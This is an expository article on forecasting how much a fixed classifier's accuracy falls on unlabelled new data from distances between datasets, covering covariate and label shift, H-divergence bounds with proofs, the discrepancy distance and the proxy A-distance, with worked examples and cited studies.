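# Predicting a classifier's accuracy drop on new data from distances between datasets

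## What is predicted, and how a distance becomes a forecast

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, chest X-rays or customer reviews, into a fixed list of classes. It learns from labelled examples, which are inputs whose correct class has already been recorded. Its accuracy is the share of inputs it sorts correctly. Accuracy is easy to measure on fresh examples of the kind the classifier learned from. It usually falls on data from another hospital, country or website, but counting the mistakes there requires labels for the new data.

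Labels for new data cost money, and sometimes they are unavailable in time whatever the budget. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note that a bank may learn of a fraud only from a chargeback, and of a loan default only months after lending the money. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, describe a local hospital that may have no expert annotations and whose MRI protocol differs from the one used for the training images. Without timely labels, engineers tend to watch how far the inputs drift, although Leest and colleagues say such drift measures correlate only weakly with real losses of performance. Forecasting from dataset distances is a more disciplined version of this practice. One measures how far the new data lie from the old, then predicts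 the accuracy loss from how much the classifier lost on other datasets at similar distances.

### The accuracy drop of a fixed classifier

The source domain is the distribution of inputs and labels that the classifier's training data came from. The target domain is the distribution someone wants to use the classifier on. The accuracy drop is the classifier's accuracy on the source domain minus its accuracy on the target domain, so a classifier that scores 92% on the source and 85% on the target has a drop of 7 percentage points. Source accuracy must be measured on held-out examples, because accuracy on the training examples would be too high. The classifier stays the same for both measurements.

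A drop can be negative, meaning that the model scores higher on the new data. In *Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026) trained models to outline the heart's left ventricle in ultrasound images and graded them by Dice score, which measures overlap with a reference outline on a scale from 0 to 1. Their model trained on the Unity dataset scored 0.923 on Unity and 0.933 on another dataset, Consensus. The sign also depends on how the drop is defined. *To Annotate or Not?* (Elsahar and Gallé, 2019) defines it as source error minus target error, which is negative when accuracy falls, but its charts show losses as positive numbers.

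The forecaster has the classifier, labelled examples from the source domain and unlabelled inputs from the target domain. The forecaster can measure source accuracy, so a forecast of the drop is also a forecast of target accuracy. When the classes in the two domains differ slightly, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues compute both accuracies over the shared classes in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*.

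The available data do not guarantee a correct forecast. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) proves that identifying a classifier's accuracy on the target data is in general as hard as identifying the optimal predictor. Every method therefore relies on some assumption, stated or not, about how the target differs from the source.

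### Covariate, label and concept shift

One can describe a domain by how often each input x occurs, P(x), and how probable each label y is given that input, P(y | x). One can also describe the same domain by its class proportions, P(y), and the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x | y).

Under covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then applied to cartoons, where the animals look different but a cat is still labeled a cat.

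Under label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia detector trained in August on chest X-rays, 0.1% of which show the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Infected lungs look the same as they did in the summer, but many more patients have them.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x). For example, soft drinks have different names in different parts of the United States, so the correct label for the same drink depends on the region. Elsahar and Gallé use the term only when P(x) stays the same. The wider definition allows P(x) to change too, and covers more of the cases that occur in practice.

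These categories can overlap. Label shift generally changes P(y | x) too. As Lipton and colleagues point out, the probability of pneumonia given a cough rises during an epidemic. What defines label shift is that the symptoms of each disease stay the same. If the input fully determines the label, covariate shift and label shift can both hold at once.

A forecaster cannot always identify the kind of shift from unlabelled inputs. In an extreme case, the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same, so accuracy collapses without any change in the inputs. Leest and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, in which a music-streaming service predicts which customers will leave, and recorded listening falls. People may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave, or a failed join between two database tables may have filled the activity column with zeros, in which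 case customers are no more likely to leave than before. Any distance computed from the recorded inputs alone can be the same in both cases.

### Drop, bound and transferability

Papers on dataset distance study several different quantities under similar names, and a result about one does not carry over to the others.

The accuracy drop is measured for one classifier and one pair of domains. A bound on target error is a theorem guaranteeing, for every classifier in a stated class, that target error is at most source error plus a distance plus a further term. The best-known example uses a distance called H-divergence. A bound can be true and still be a poor forecast. If a classifier gets 12% of target inputs wrong and the bound is 70%, the bound is correct but gives little help to a hospital deciding whether to use the classifier. The theorem also fixes the weight on the distance in advance.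 A forecaster estimates that weight from data, giving up the guarantee in the hope of a more accurate forecast.

Transferability concerns a different situation, in which the model will be trained further. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for how effectively the knowledge in a source task can serve a new one. This usually involves fine-tuning, where a model trains on the source data and then on labelled target data. *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (2025) reports experiments of this type, with models that start from the photo collection ImageNet and then train on each of the six domains of another collection, DomainNet. Because target labels help so much, a photo classifier could lose 40 points of accuracy on sketches and still be an excellent starting point for training a sketch classifier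 on a few hundred labelled sketches.

Some papers compare a model trained on the source with one trained on the target. Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *OT on the Map*, train one model on the source country and another on the target country, test both on the target country, and take the relative difference. *Wireless Dataset Similarity* (2026) also treats a model trained on the target dataset as the ideal. Zhang and colleagues do no fine-tuning, so their measure resembles an accuracy drop, but the two can differ widely. Suppose a classifier scores 90% on its source and 70% on the target, and a classifier trained on the target scores 72% there. The accuracy drop is 20 points, but the loss by Zhang and colleagues' formula is under 3%, because the target is hard even for a classifier trained on it.

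### The forecasting procedure

The standard method needs some reference domains: domains other than the source and the target for which labels exist.

1. Run the fixed classifier on each reference domain and subtract its accuracy there from its source accuracy. This gives one measured drop per domain.
2. Compute the distance from the source domain to each reference domain.
3. Fit a straight line, drop = a + b × distance, choosing a and b to make the squared gaps between the line and the measured drops as small as possible.
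4. Compute the same distance from the source domain to the unlabelled target domain.
5. Read the forecast drop off the line.

In an invented example, a classifier trained to tell favourable from unfavourable book reviews scores 90% on them. Its accuracy drops by 2 points on film reviews, which lie at distance 0.2 from the book reviews, by 5 points on toy reviews (distance 0.4), by 7 on kitchenware reviews (0.6) and by 10 on car-part reviews (0.8). The best-fitting line is drop = 13 × distance − 0.5. Reviews of garden tools, which nobody has labelled, lie at distance 0.7, so the forecast is a drop of 8.6 points, to an accuracy of 81.4%.

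Reference domains are the hardest input to obtain. Elsahar and Gallé tested on review sentiment with 23 domains (21 Amazon product categories, Yelp and IMDB), which gave 506 ordered source-target pairs. When they sampled fewer reference domains, about three were enough for an acceptable error. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, create reference domains by pasting new backgrounds into labelled source images and rotating, shifting or recolouring the results. This yields thousands of altered datasets whose labels are already available. They then fit a line that predicts accuracy itself, rather than the drop in accuracy, from distance.

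A line that predicts accuracy drop from distance applies only to the classifier it was fitted to. Elsahar and Gallé found that the trend between distance and drop differed from one source domain to the next. In ultrasound, a model that Elyasi and colleagues trained on the CAMUS dataset scored 0.935 on CAMUS and 0.514 on EchoNet-Dynamic, a drop of 0.42. When they trained on EchoNet-Dynamic and tested on CAMUS, the drop was 0.14. A symmetric distance between the two datasets is the same in both directions, so a single line based on that distance alone can't predict both drops correctly.

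### Scoring a forecast

Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of distance and drop lie to a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation does the same with ranks, so it reaches 1 whenever a larger distance always goes with a larger drop, even if the relationship isn't linear. If accuracy is used instead of drop, a good distance has a correlation near −1. Neither correlation depends on the units of the distance or on whether a particular line predicts the right drops.

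R² compares the squared errors of the forecasts with the squared errors from always predicting the average measured drop. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting that average, and on new domains R² can be negative. Many papers compute R² for a line fitted to the same points they score, in which case it equals the square of the Pearson correlation and cannot be negative. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between forecast and measurement, in accuracy points. Spearman correlation is enough for choosing which of ten hospitals to inspect first, but deciding whether a classifier clears 85% accuracy requires a small MAE.

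An MAE means little without a baseline, and the natural one always predicts the mean drop of the reference domains. On sentiment, Elsahar and Gallé's best distance had an MAE of 2.15 points, against 5.2 for that baseline. On part-of-speech tagging, where the program marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on, the same distance had a lower MAE of 0.89, but the baseline's was only 1.06 because the drops there were all similar.

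The forecast's accuracy also depends on which domains the regression was fitted on. Elyasi and colleagues, who combined many distance features, report an R² of 0.61 when they held out a whole target dataset and 0.48 when they held out a whole source dataset.

Correlation and MAE can disagree completely when the line is applied to a different family of shifts. For example, the line for the book-review classifier might be applied to book reviews from four other websites, each with its own page layout. Layout makes the text look very different but hardly affects whether a review is favourable.

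| Website | Distance | Measured drop | Forecast drop | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 3 | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| C | 0.8 | 4 | 9.9 | 5.9 |
| D | 0.9 | 5 | 11.2 | 6.2 |

The distance ranks the websites perfectly by measured accuracy drop (Spearman correlation of 1), and its Pearson correlation with the drop is 0.98. But when the line fitted on four other domains is used to forecast the drops on the websites, the MAE is 6 points, compared with 0.2 on those four domains. Always guessing 6 points, the mean drop on the four domains, gives a lower MAE of 2.75. The R² of the forecasts for the websites is about −15.

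Across Deng and Zheng's altered datasets, the Spearman correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91. Their fitted line for a handwritten-digit classifier predicted 26.28% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, where the true accuracy was 25.46%. On a set of postal digits, it predicted 50.14%, but the true accuracy was 64.08%. The line for their object classifier predicted 79.77% on Caltech, a collection of ordinary photographs, where the true accuracy was 93.40%.

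Guillory and colleagues deliberately kept synthetic and natural shifts apart. They fitted their regression lines on digitally corrupted ImageNet pictures, then tested them on other corruptions and on natural shifts such as sketches and newly collected photographs. Using the Fréchet distance, which compares the mean and spread of a network's internal features and which Deng and Zheng also used, they got an MAE of 3.9 points on the unseen corruptions. On the natural shifts, the same method did worse than averaging the classifier's own confidence scores, which requires no distance or regression and had an MAE of 9.2 points. Assuming no drop would have given an MAE of 23 points.

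## H-divergence and the bound on target error

Much of the work on dataset distance starts from a theorem that limits how much a classifier's error can rise from a source domain to a target domain. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved it in *A theory of learning from different domains* for tasks with two classes, 0 and 1. Error is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong, so the accuracy drop equals target error minus source error.

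### The variation distance and its two faults

The theorem improves on a simpler one that uses the variation distance. This distance is twice the largest difference, over all sets of inputs, between a set's probability in the source domain and its probability in the target domain. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no inputs in common.

The simpler theorem states that target error is at most source error plus the variation distance plus the average difference between the source and target labelling functions, which give the probability that an input belongs to class 1. The proof moves from source to target in two steps. Switching to the target's labelling function while keeping the source inputs changes the error by at most the average difference between the functions. Switching to the target inputs then changes it by at most the variation distance, because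 the inputs the classifier gets wrong form a set, and no set's probability changes by more than that distance.

Ben-David and colleagues give two reasons for replacing the variation distance. One is that it cannot, in general, be estimated accurately from finite samples. *Detecting Change in Data Streams* (Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke, 2004) cites a result about inputs that can take n different values. Some pairs of distributions have a variation distance of at least 1/3, yet no test is likely to distinguish them using samples much smaller than n^(2/3). With a billion possible values, that is about a million examples, and there are far more than a billion possible photographs or reviews.

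The other reason is that the variation distance counts differences on sets that no classifier in use would pick out. Kifer and colleagues imagine two distributions that differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5. For practical purposes they are the same, but their variation distance is 0.2. A bound that includes this 0.2 allows accuracy to drop by 20 points, though this difference could not cause such a drop in any ordinary classifier.

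### Restricting the sets

Kifer and colleagues wanted to detect changes in the distribution of a data stream, such as environmental readings. They chose the sets of interest in advance, for example rectangles on a map, and looked for the largest change in probability among those sets only.

H-divergence applies this idea to classifiers. Let H be a class of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers that use the same word counts. Each classifier defines a set of inputs, those it assigns to class 1. The H-divergence between two distributions is twice the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one of these sets. If H consists of the threshold classifiers, which assign a number to class 1 when it is at or above some cut-off, the distance in the ninth-decimal example falls from 0.2 to about a billionth.

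Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that the sensitivity of the H-divergence depends on H. The divergence between any two distributions is 0 if H contains only the two classifiers that give every input the same label, and it equals the variation distance if H contains every possible classifier.

If H has a finite VC dimension, the H-divergence between two samples approaches the true divergence as the samples grow, whatever the distributions are. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. The threshold classifiers have a VC dimension of 1, and straight lines that divide a plane have a VC dimension of 3. The number of adjustable parameters is not a reliable guide to the VC dimension. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives the example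 of a class built from sine waves, which has one parameter and an infinite VC dimension. One way to compute the divergence between samples is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, which leads to the proxy A-distance.

### Why the theorem needs disagreement sets

The H-divergence compares how often each classifier predicts "class 1" in the two domains, whereas a classifier's error is how often its prediction differs from the correct label.

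The H-divergence between two domains can be 0 even when a classifier in H does much worse on the target. Suppose the task is to tell polar bears from brown bears in photographs. In the source domain, half the photographs show a polar bear on snow and half show a brown bear on grass. In the target domain, the photographs come from zoos, and half show a polar bear on grass and half show a brown bear on snow. H contains two classifiers, one that answers "polar" when the fur is white and one that answers "polar" when the background is snow. Each answers "polar" for half the photographs in each domain, so the H-divergence is 0. But the two classifiers agree on every source photograph and disagree on every target photograph, and the background classifier's error rises from 0 to 100%.

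*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) first stated the theorem with the H-divergence. That version gives a bound of 0% on the background classifier's error on the zoo photographs. *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, 2007) pointed out the faulty step and replaced the H-divergence with half the HΔH-divergence. Each pair of classifiers in H has a set of inputs on which the two disagree, and the HΔH-divergence is twice the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any such set. The fur and background classifiers disagree on none of the source photographs and all of the target photographs, so the HΔH-divergence is 2, the highest possible value. The corrected bound on the background classifier's target error is 100%, which equals its actual error.

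### The theorem and its proof

Write S(h) for the source error of a classifier h and T(h) for its target error. Write S(h, g) for the share of source inputs on which classifiers h and g disagree, and T(h, g) for the share of target inputs on which they disagree. Let d be the HΔH-divergence between the source and target inputs. Finally, let h* be the classifier in H with the smallest sum of source and target error, and let λ be that sum, the ideal joint error: λ = S(h*) + T(h*). For every classifier h in H,

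T(h) ≤ S(h) + ½d + λ.

The proof takes five steps.

1. T(h) ≤ T(h*) + T(h, h*). If h gets a target input wrong, then either h* also gets it wrong or h and h* disagree on it.
2. T(h, h*) ≤ S(h, h*) + |T(h, h*) − S(h, h*)|. The disagreement on the target is at most the disagreement on the source plus the difference between the two.
3. |T(h, h*) − S(h, h*)| ≤ ½d. The inputs on which h and h* disagree form one of the sets in the definition of d, and d is twice the largest change in probability of any such set.
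4. S(h, h*) ≤ S(h) + S(h*). With two classes, if h and h* disagree on an input, one of them is wrong.
5. Putting these together gives T(h) ≤ T(h*) + S(h) + S(h*) + ½d, and the two errors of h* add up to λ.

The same argument works with source and target exchanged, so the accuracy drop of any classifier in H lies between −(½d + λ) and ½d + λ.

The theorem can be informative even when the domains have no inputs in common. Suppose the interval from 0 to 1 consists of 100 equal strips, and the source inputs are uniform over the odd-numbered strips and the target inputs over the even-numbered ones. The variation distance is 2. But two threshold classifiers disagree on an interval, and every interval has nearly the same probability in both domains. The largest difference is 0.02, the probability of one strip, so the HΔH-divergence is 0.04. If a single threshold gives the correct labels in both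 domains, λ is 0, and no threshold classifier can lose more than 2 points of accuracy from source to target.

In practice one has to estimate d from samples, and the theorem charges for this. With n unlabelled inputs from each domain, and v the VC dimension of H, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ after adding the term

4 × √((2v ln(2n) + ln(2/δ)) / n).

The sampling term in the bound can be very large. Ben-David and colleagues illustrated their theory on Amazon reviews with linear classifiers, which took the counts of 1,600 words and word pairs as input and so had a VC dimension of 1,601. They had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per domain. With 5,500 reviews per domain and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is about 9, although no error can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 420 million reviews from each domain. They acknowledge that they had far too little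 data for the bound to give meaningful numbers.

The HΔH-divergence is also intractable to compute exactly for linear classifiers, and the approximation that Ben-David and colleagues use can only underestimate it. With an underestimate in place of the true divergence, the theorem no longer guarantees an upper bound on target error.

### The discrepancy distance

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the theory to predictors whose errors vary in size, such as programs that predict prices. They start from a loss function, which measures how large the error is when a program predicts one value and another is correct. Any two predictors in H have an average loss between their predictions on the source inputs and another on the target inputs. The discrepancy distance is the largest difference between these two averages over all pairs in H. If the loss is 1 for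 different labels and 0 for equal ones, the discrepancy distance is half the HΔH-divergence.

As an example with squared loss, let H contain the predictors that multiply a number x by a weight between −1 and 1. Two such predictions differ by x times some number between −2 and 2, so the discrepancy distance is four times the absolute difference between the average of x² in the source domain and its average in the target domain. If source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the average is 1/3. If target inputs are uniform between 0.5 and 1, it is 7/12, and the discrepancy distance is 1. Two quite different distributions can have the same average of x². Their discrepancy distance is then 0, which is correct for this class because each pair of predictors has the same average squared difference under both distributions.

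Mansour and colleagues also proved a different bound on target error. It holds for losses that obey the triangle inequality, on which steps 1 and 4 of the proof rely. Absolute error obeys it and squared error does not, so they treat squared error separately. The bound adds up four quantities:

- the target error of the best classifier for the target
- the average loss, on source inputs, between the classifier in use and the best classifier for the source
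- the discrepancy distance
- the average loss, on source inputs, between the two best classifiers

The bound by Mansour and colleagues can be much lower than the one by Ben-David and colleagues. Suppose source and target are identical and the classifier in use is the best one in H, which gets 10% of inputs wrong. Then λ is 20%, because it is the sum of that classifier's errors on the two domains, and the bound by Ben-David and colleagues is 10% + 0 + 20% = 30%. The bound by Mansour and colleagues is 10%, which equals the actual target error. Neither bound is lower in every case, and both contain a quantity that depends on the target labels.

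### Two classifiers with the same bound

Even when λ is known to be 0, the theorem's bound can be far from the measured error. Suppose the source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the target inputs are uniform between 0.5 and 1, and H is the set of threshold classifiers. Two threshold classifiers disagree on the interval between their thresholds. The interval from 0 to 0.5 contains half of the source inputs and none of the target inputs, and no interval has a larger difference in probability. The HΔH-divergence is twice this difference, so it is 1. The correct rule is a threshold and is the same in both domains, so λ is 0.

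The table compares two cases. In each, the learned threshold is 0.1 below the true one, and the classifier mislabels the inputs in between.

| True threshold | Learned threshold | Source error | Target error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |

In the first case, the mistakes lie between 0.5 and 0.6, where target inputs are twice as dense as source inputs, so the error doubles and accuracy drops by 10 points. In the second, they lie between 0.3 and 0.4, where there are no target inputs, so the error falls to zero and accuracy rises by 10 points.

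Both rows have the same input distributions, source error and λ, so any forecast computed from these alone, including one read off a fitted line, is the same for both. A forecast of no drop misses both true values by 10 points, and any other forecast misses one of them by more.

The bound doesn't depend on the direction of the change, and it is also loose. The target inputs are at most twice as dense as the source inputs, so a classifier with a source error of 0.1 can have a target error of at most 0.2 if the labelling rule stays the same. The bound of 0.6 is three times as high because the theorem adds half the divergence, 0.5, to every classifier's source error. That 0.5 comes from the pair of classifiers in H whose rate of disagreement changes most between source and target. One such pair has thresholds at 0.5 and 1, and disagrees on half of the source inputs and all of the target inputs.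 If 0.5 were the true threshold and 1 the learned one, the classifier would put practically every input in class 0. Its error would rise from 0.5 on the source to 1 on the target, which equals the bound, but nobody would deploy a classifier with a source error of 0.5.

Several authors have tried to exclude such irrelevant pairs. Some later divergences fix one member of the pair to be the classifier in use, which lowers the bound for the second row from 0.6 to 0.4. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) restricts the H-divergence to classifiers with a low error in at least one of the two domains. The result is never larger than the ordinary H-divergence, but finding all the qualifying classifiers requires labels from both domains.

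### The term that needs target labels

A forecaster can measure source error and, with enough unlabelled inputs, estimate the divergence, but estimating λ requires target labels to measure how well h* does on the target. Ben-David and colleagues observe that anyone with enough target labels to do this accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. They treat λ as negligible for their review data because one classifier probably works for every product, by giving positive words a high weight and negative words a low one.

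If λ is large, a small divergence does not guarantee a low target error. In the earlier example of swapped "cat" and "dog" labels, the divergence is 0. Every classifier labels each picture correctly in one domain and wrongly in the other, so its two errors add up to 1 and λ is 1. The theorem still holds, but its bound is at least 1, so it allows any target error.

Zhao and colleagues show that λ can also go from 0 to 1 when only the representation of the inputs changes. In their example, source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with class 1 above −0.5, and target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with class 1 below 1.5. A classifier that assigns class 1 to everything between −0.5 and 1.5 is perfect in both domains. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both sets uniform between 0 and 1, so any distance between the two input distributions is zero.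 But class 1 is now the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target, so a classifier with perfect source accuracy gets every target input wrong.

This matters for forecasting because many dataset distances compare a neural network's internal features instead of the raw inputs. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites evidence that real networks behave similarly. The network DANN learns features that make the two domains hard to tell apart. The lowest joint error that a classifier could reach on those features was much higher than on the features of ResNet-50, an image network pre-trained without this objective. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, concludes more generally that if the best shared classifier is bad, bringing the input distributions together cannot make the target error small.

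Enlarging H can only lower λ, because there are more candidates for h*, but it can only raise the divergence, because there are more pairs of classifiers that might disagree. It may not remove λ either. With swapped labels, λ stays at 1 even if H contains every possible classifier, and the divergence is then the variation distance, with both of its faults. Some researchers still assume that λ is 0. *Euclid's Gift* (2025), which uses geometry problems to improve the spatial reasoning of models that process images and text, argues that the term can be left out because, as models and training data grow, some model will do well on both tasks.

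Proofs that avoid λ end up with a similar term in its place. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) compares h with the target's labelling function instead of with h*, which replaces λ with the average difference between the source and target labelling functions. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) replaces the worst pair of classifiers with an average over classifiers drawn from a chosen distribution. This deals with the looseness caused by irrelevant pairs, but the bound still contains a term that nobody can estimate without target labels.

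Reference domains have labels, so an engineer can estimate λ for each, for instance by training one classifier on the combined source and reference data and adding its error rates on the two. Using that value for the target assumes that the target's labelling rule is as close to the source's as the reference domains' rules are. Suppose a hospital has estimated half the divergence at 0.03 and, from other hospitals, λ at 0.02. If both figures are right for its own scans, accuracy can drop by at most 5 points. If its radiologists judge borderline scans differently, λ might be 0.15 for the same images, and the limit would be 18 points.

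## Proxy A-distance: using a domain classifier's error as a forecast

One can estimate an H-divergence by training a second classifier to predict which domain an input came from. If this domain classifier's accuracy is near chance, the domains are close, and the higher its accuracy, the farther apart they are. Ben-David and colleagues suggested this estimate in 2006 under the name proxy A-distance, or PAD. "A-distance" is another name for the H-divergence, with a collection A of sets in place of the class H. The domain classifier needs inputs from both domains but no class labels, so a forecaster can compute PAD for an unlabelled target.

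### Computing PAD

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, used this procedure:

1. Pool the source and target inputs, and label each source input 0 and each target input 1.
2. Split the pool at random into two halves.
3. Train linear classifiers on one half to predict the 0s and 1s, varying how closely they may fit the training examples.
4. Measure the error of each classifier on the other half.
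5. Take the lowest of these errors, ε, and compute PAD = 2(1 − 2ε).

Suppose the second half contains 1,000 book reviews from the source domain and 1,000 film reviews from the target domain. The best domain classifier mistakes 120 book reviews for film reviews and 80 film reviews for book reviews, so ε is 200/2,000 = 0.1 and PAD is 1.6. The formula follows from the definition of the H-divergence. This classifier labels 92% of the film reviews and 12% of the book reviews as target, a difference of 0.8, and twice that is 1.6. A domain classifier that guesses at random has an ε of 0.5 and a PAD of 0, and one that makes no mistakes has a PAD of 2.

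Some papers, including the one by Elsahar and Gallé, leave out the factor of 2 and use 1 − 2ε, which gives 0.8 in this example. This doesn't change the forecast, because a line fitted to the halved distances has twice the slope, but it matters when comparing values across papers.

The formula assumes equal numbers of inputs from the two domains. With 9,000 source inputs and 1,000 target inputs, a classifier that always answers "source" has an error of 0.1, so PAD would be 1.6 even if the two distributions were identical. Ruder, Ghaffari and Breslin (2017) avoid this problem in *Data Selection Strategies for Multi-Domain Sentiment Analysis* by sampling as many source examples as target examples. Averaging the two domains' error rates also works.

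The error must also come from inputs that the domain classifier did not train on. Ganin and colleagues describe each Amazon review by 5,000 counts of words and word pairs. With that many features, a linear classifier can usually separate 2,000 training reviews perfectly even if their domain labels are random. PAD measured on those training reviews would therefore be close to 2 even for identical domains. Step 5 of the procedure leaves a much smaller upward bias in PAD, because the lowest of several noisy errors tends to be slightly below the true error.

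Proxy A-distance (PAD) tends to underestimate the true A-distance, since training seldom finds the best domain classifier in H. PAD therefore doesn't guarantee anything about the accuracy drop, and its usefulness for forecasting depends on how well it correlates with measured drops.

### Saturation

PAD reaches its maximum of 2 when the domain classifier makes no mistakes. Suppose the source inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target inputs are the same numbers with a constant added. The best threshold classifier gives a PAD of 0.4 if the constant is 0.2, 1 if it is 0.5 and 2 if it is 1. PAD stays at 2 for any larger constant, so shifts of 1 and 100 give the same PAD.

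Many pairs of real datasets are close to this ceiling. *SuperCM* (2025) reports PADs of 1.97 and 1.98 under an ordinary training loss for two pairs of domains in Office-31, a collection of office-object photographs for testing adaptation methods. These values mean that the domain classifier was wrong on about 1% of the images or fewer. In Elsahar and Gallé's sentiment data, PAD ran from about 0.65 to 1 on the halved scale, while accuracy drops ran from about 0 to 30 points. A small difference in PAD can therefore correspond to a difference in accuracy drop that matters a great deal to a user.

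Saturated PAD values don't help a fitted line predict accuracy drops. If four reference domains all have a PAD of 2 and the classifier's accuracy drops by 3, 8, 15 and 30 points on them, the best forecast for a fifth domain at the same distance is the average drop, 14 points, which is the same as always guessing the mean.

### The choice of domain classifier and the number of examples

PAD for the same two domains can vary with the type of classifier one trains. Suppose again that the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the target inputs are spread evenly over the two outer quarters of that interval. The best threshold classifier has an error of 0.375, so PAD is 0.5. A classifier that can pick out an interval labels everything between 0.25 and 0.75 as source, which gives an error of 0.25 and a PAD of 1.

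According to the theory, the domain classifier should be the same kind as the task classifier, and Ben-David and colleagues used linear classifiers for both. A much more powerful domain classifier will detect differences between the datasets that cannot affect the task, and PAD will saturate sooner.

PAD depends on the features as well as the classifier. Ganin and colleagues found that PAD tends to rise with the number of features, so they compared two networks only after giving both a hidden layer of 100 units. They also reproduced an earlier result with mSDA, which learns new features from unlabelled reviews by reconstructing them from corrupted copies. PAD between product categories was higher on the mSDA features than on the raw word counts, yet classifiers trained on the mSDA features did better on new categories. Across their 12 source-target pairs, a linear classifier's average target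 accuracy was 76.0% with the word counts and 80.2% with the mSDA features.

Ganin and colleagues remark that this seems to contradict the theory. Part of the explanation is that they joined the mSDA features to the original word counts, which gave 30,000 features instead of 5,000. Adding features enlarges H, which can lower the ideal joint error but cannot lower the true divergence. The domain classifier's error does not reflect a drop in the ideal joint error, so PAD values are comparable only when they come from the same features.

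With few training examples, the domain classifier is less accurate than it could be, so PAD is too low. An engineer who has 10,000 reviews from each reference domain and 200 from the target would tend to underestimate the target's distance from the source, and so forecast too small a drop. Using 200 reviews from every domain would make the distances comparable. PAD also has random error because the number of held-out examples is limited. With 1,000 of them and ε near 0.1, the standard error of PAD is about 0.04. Near ε = 0.5 it is about 0.06, so a PAD of 0.05 is indistinguishable from 0.

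### The first use on product reviews

Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007) introduced the measure to sentiment analysis in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, to study how well a classifier trained on reviews of one type of product would adapt to another. They report that their measure of domain similarity "correlates well with the potential for adaptation", and suggest using it to choose a few product types whose reviews should be labeled, so that classifiers trained on them would transfer to many others.

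Their experiments used reviews of four product types: books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Ruder and colleagues recount that adaptation worked better between electronics and kitchen appliances, which are similar, than between books and electronics. Ganin and colleagues later reported, for the same four types, that a linear classifier trained on electronics reviews labelled 84.7% of kitchen reviews correctly, 72.6% of DVD reviews and 70.5% of book reviews.

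Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira trained the domain classifier by minimising the Huber loss, a smooth penalty that grows with the size of a mistake. Elsahar and Gallé tried both this loss and a more common one and got very similar results.

Ben-David and colleagues ran the same comparison in 2010 with apparel reviews as the target and again found that the distance "correlates well" with the loss from training on one domain and testing on another. More distant source domains led to higher target error. They warn against reading the distance as an error rate, since for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above 1/2.

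This evidence supports little more than a ranking. Four domains provide only six distances, because PAD is the same in both directions, and "correlates well" is not a measure of how many points off a forecast would be. Ruder and colleagues instead used the domain classifier to select training data. They scored each source example by the domain classifier's probability that it came from the target, and trained the sentiment classifier on the highest-scoring examples. On a mixture of tweets and reviews, this generally worked better than the similarity measures that researchers usually pair with the same features.

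### Forecasting the drop: PAD and PAD*

Elsahar and Gallé turned PAD into a forecast in accuracy points. For sentiment, they used the 23 domains described earlier, counting reviews with one to three stars as negative and those with four or five as positive. For part-of-speech tagging, they used eight domains of English text with about 4,000 sentences each, which gave 56 ordered pairs. They trained a neural network that reads text word by word in both directions on each source domain, then fitted one line per network.

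They computed PAD by training a network of similar design to tell raw source texts from raw target texts. They worried that such a network might rely on features irrelevant to the task. In their example, the task is finding names in newsgroup messages. The "To:" line at the top of a message is an excellent clue to which newsgroup it came from, but it has little to do with recognising names.

Their remedy, PAD*, measures the distance inside the task network. They freeze the trained network, run source and target texts through it, and take the output of its last layer before the final decision. The domain classifier then uses this output to tell the domains apart. Because the network learned to pick out what matters for sentiment, its last layer should carry less irrelevant information than the text itself. Unlike PAD, which depends only on the two sets of texts, PAD* changes when an engineer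 retrains the task network.

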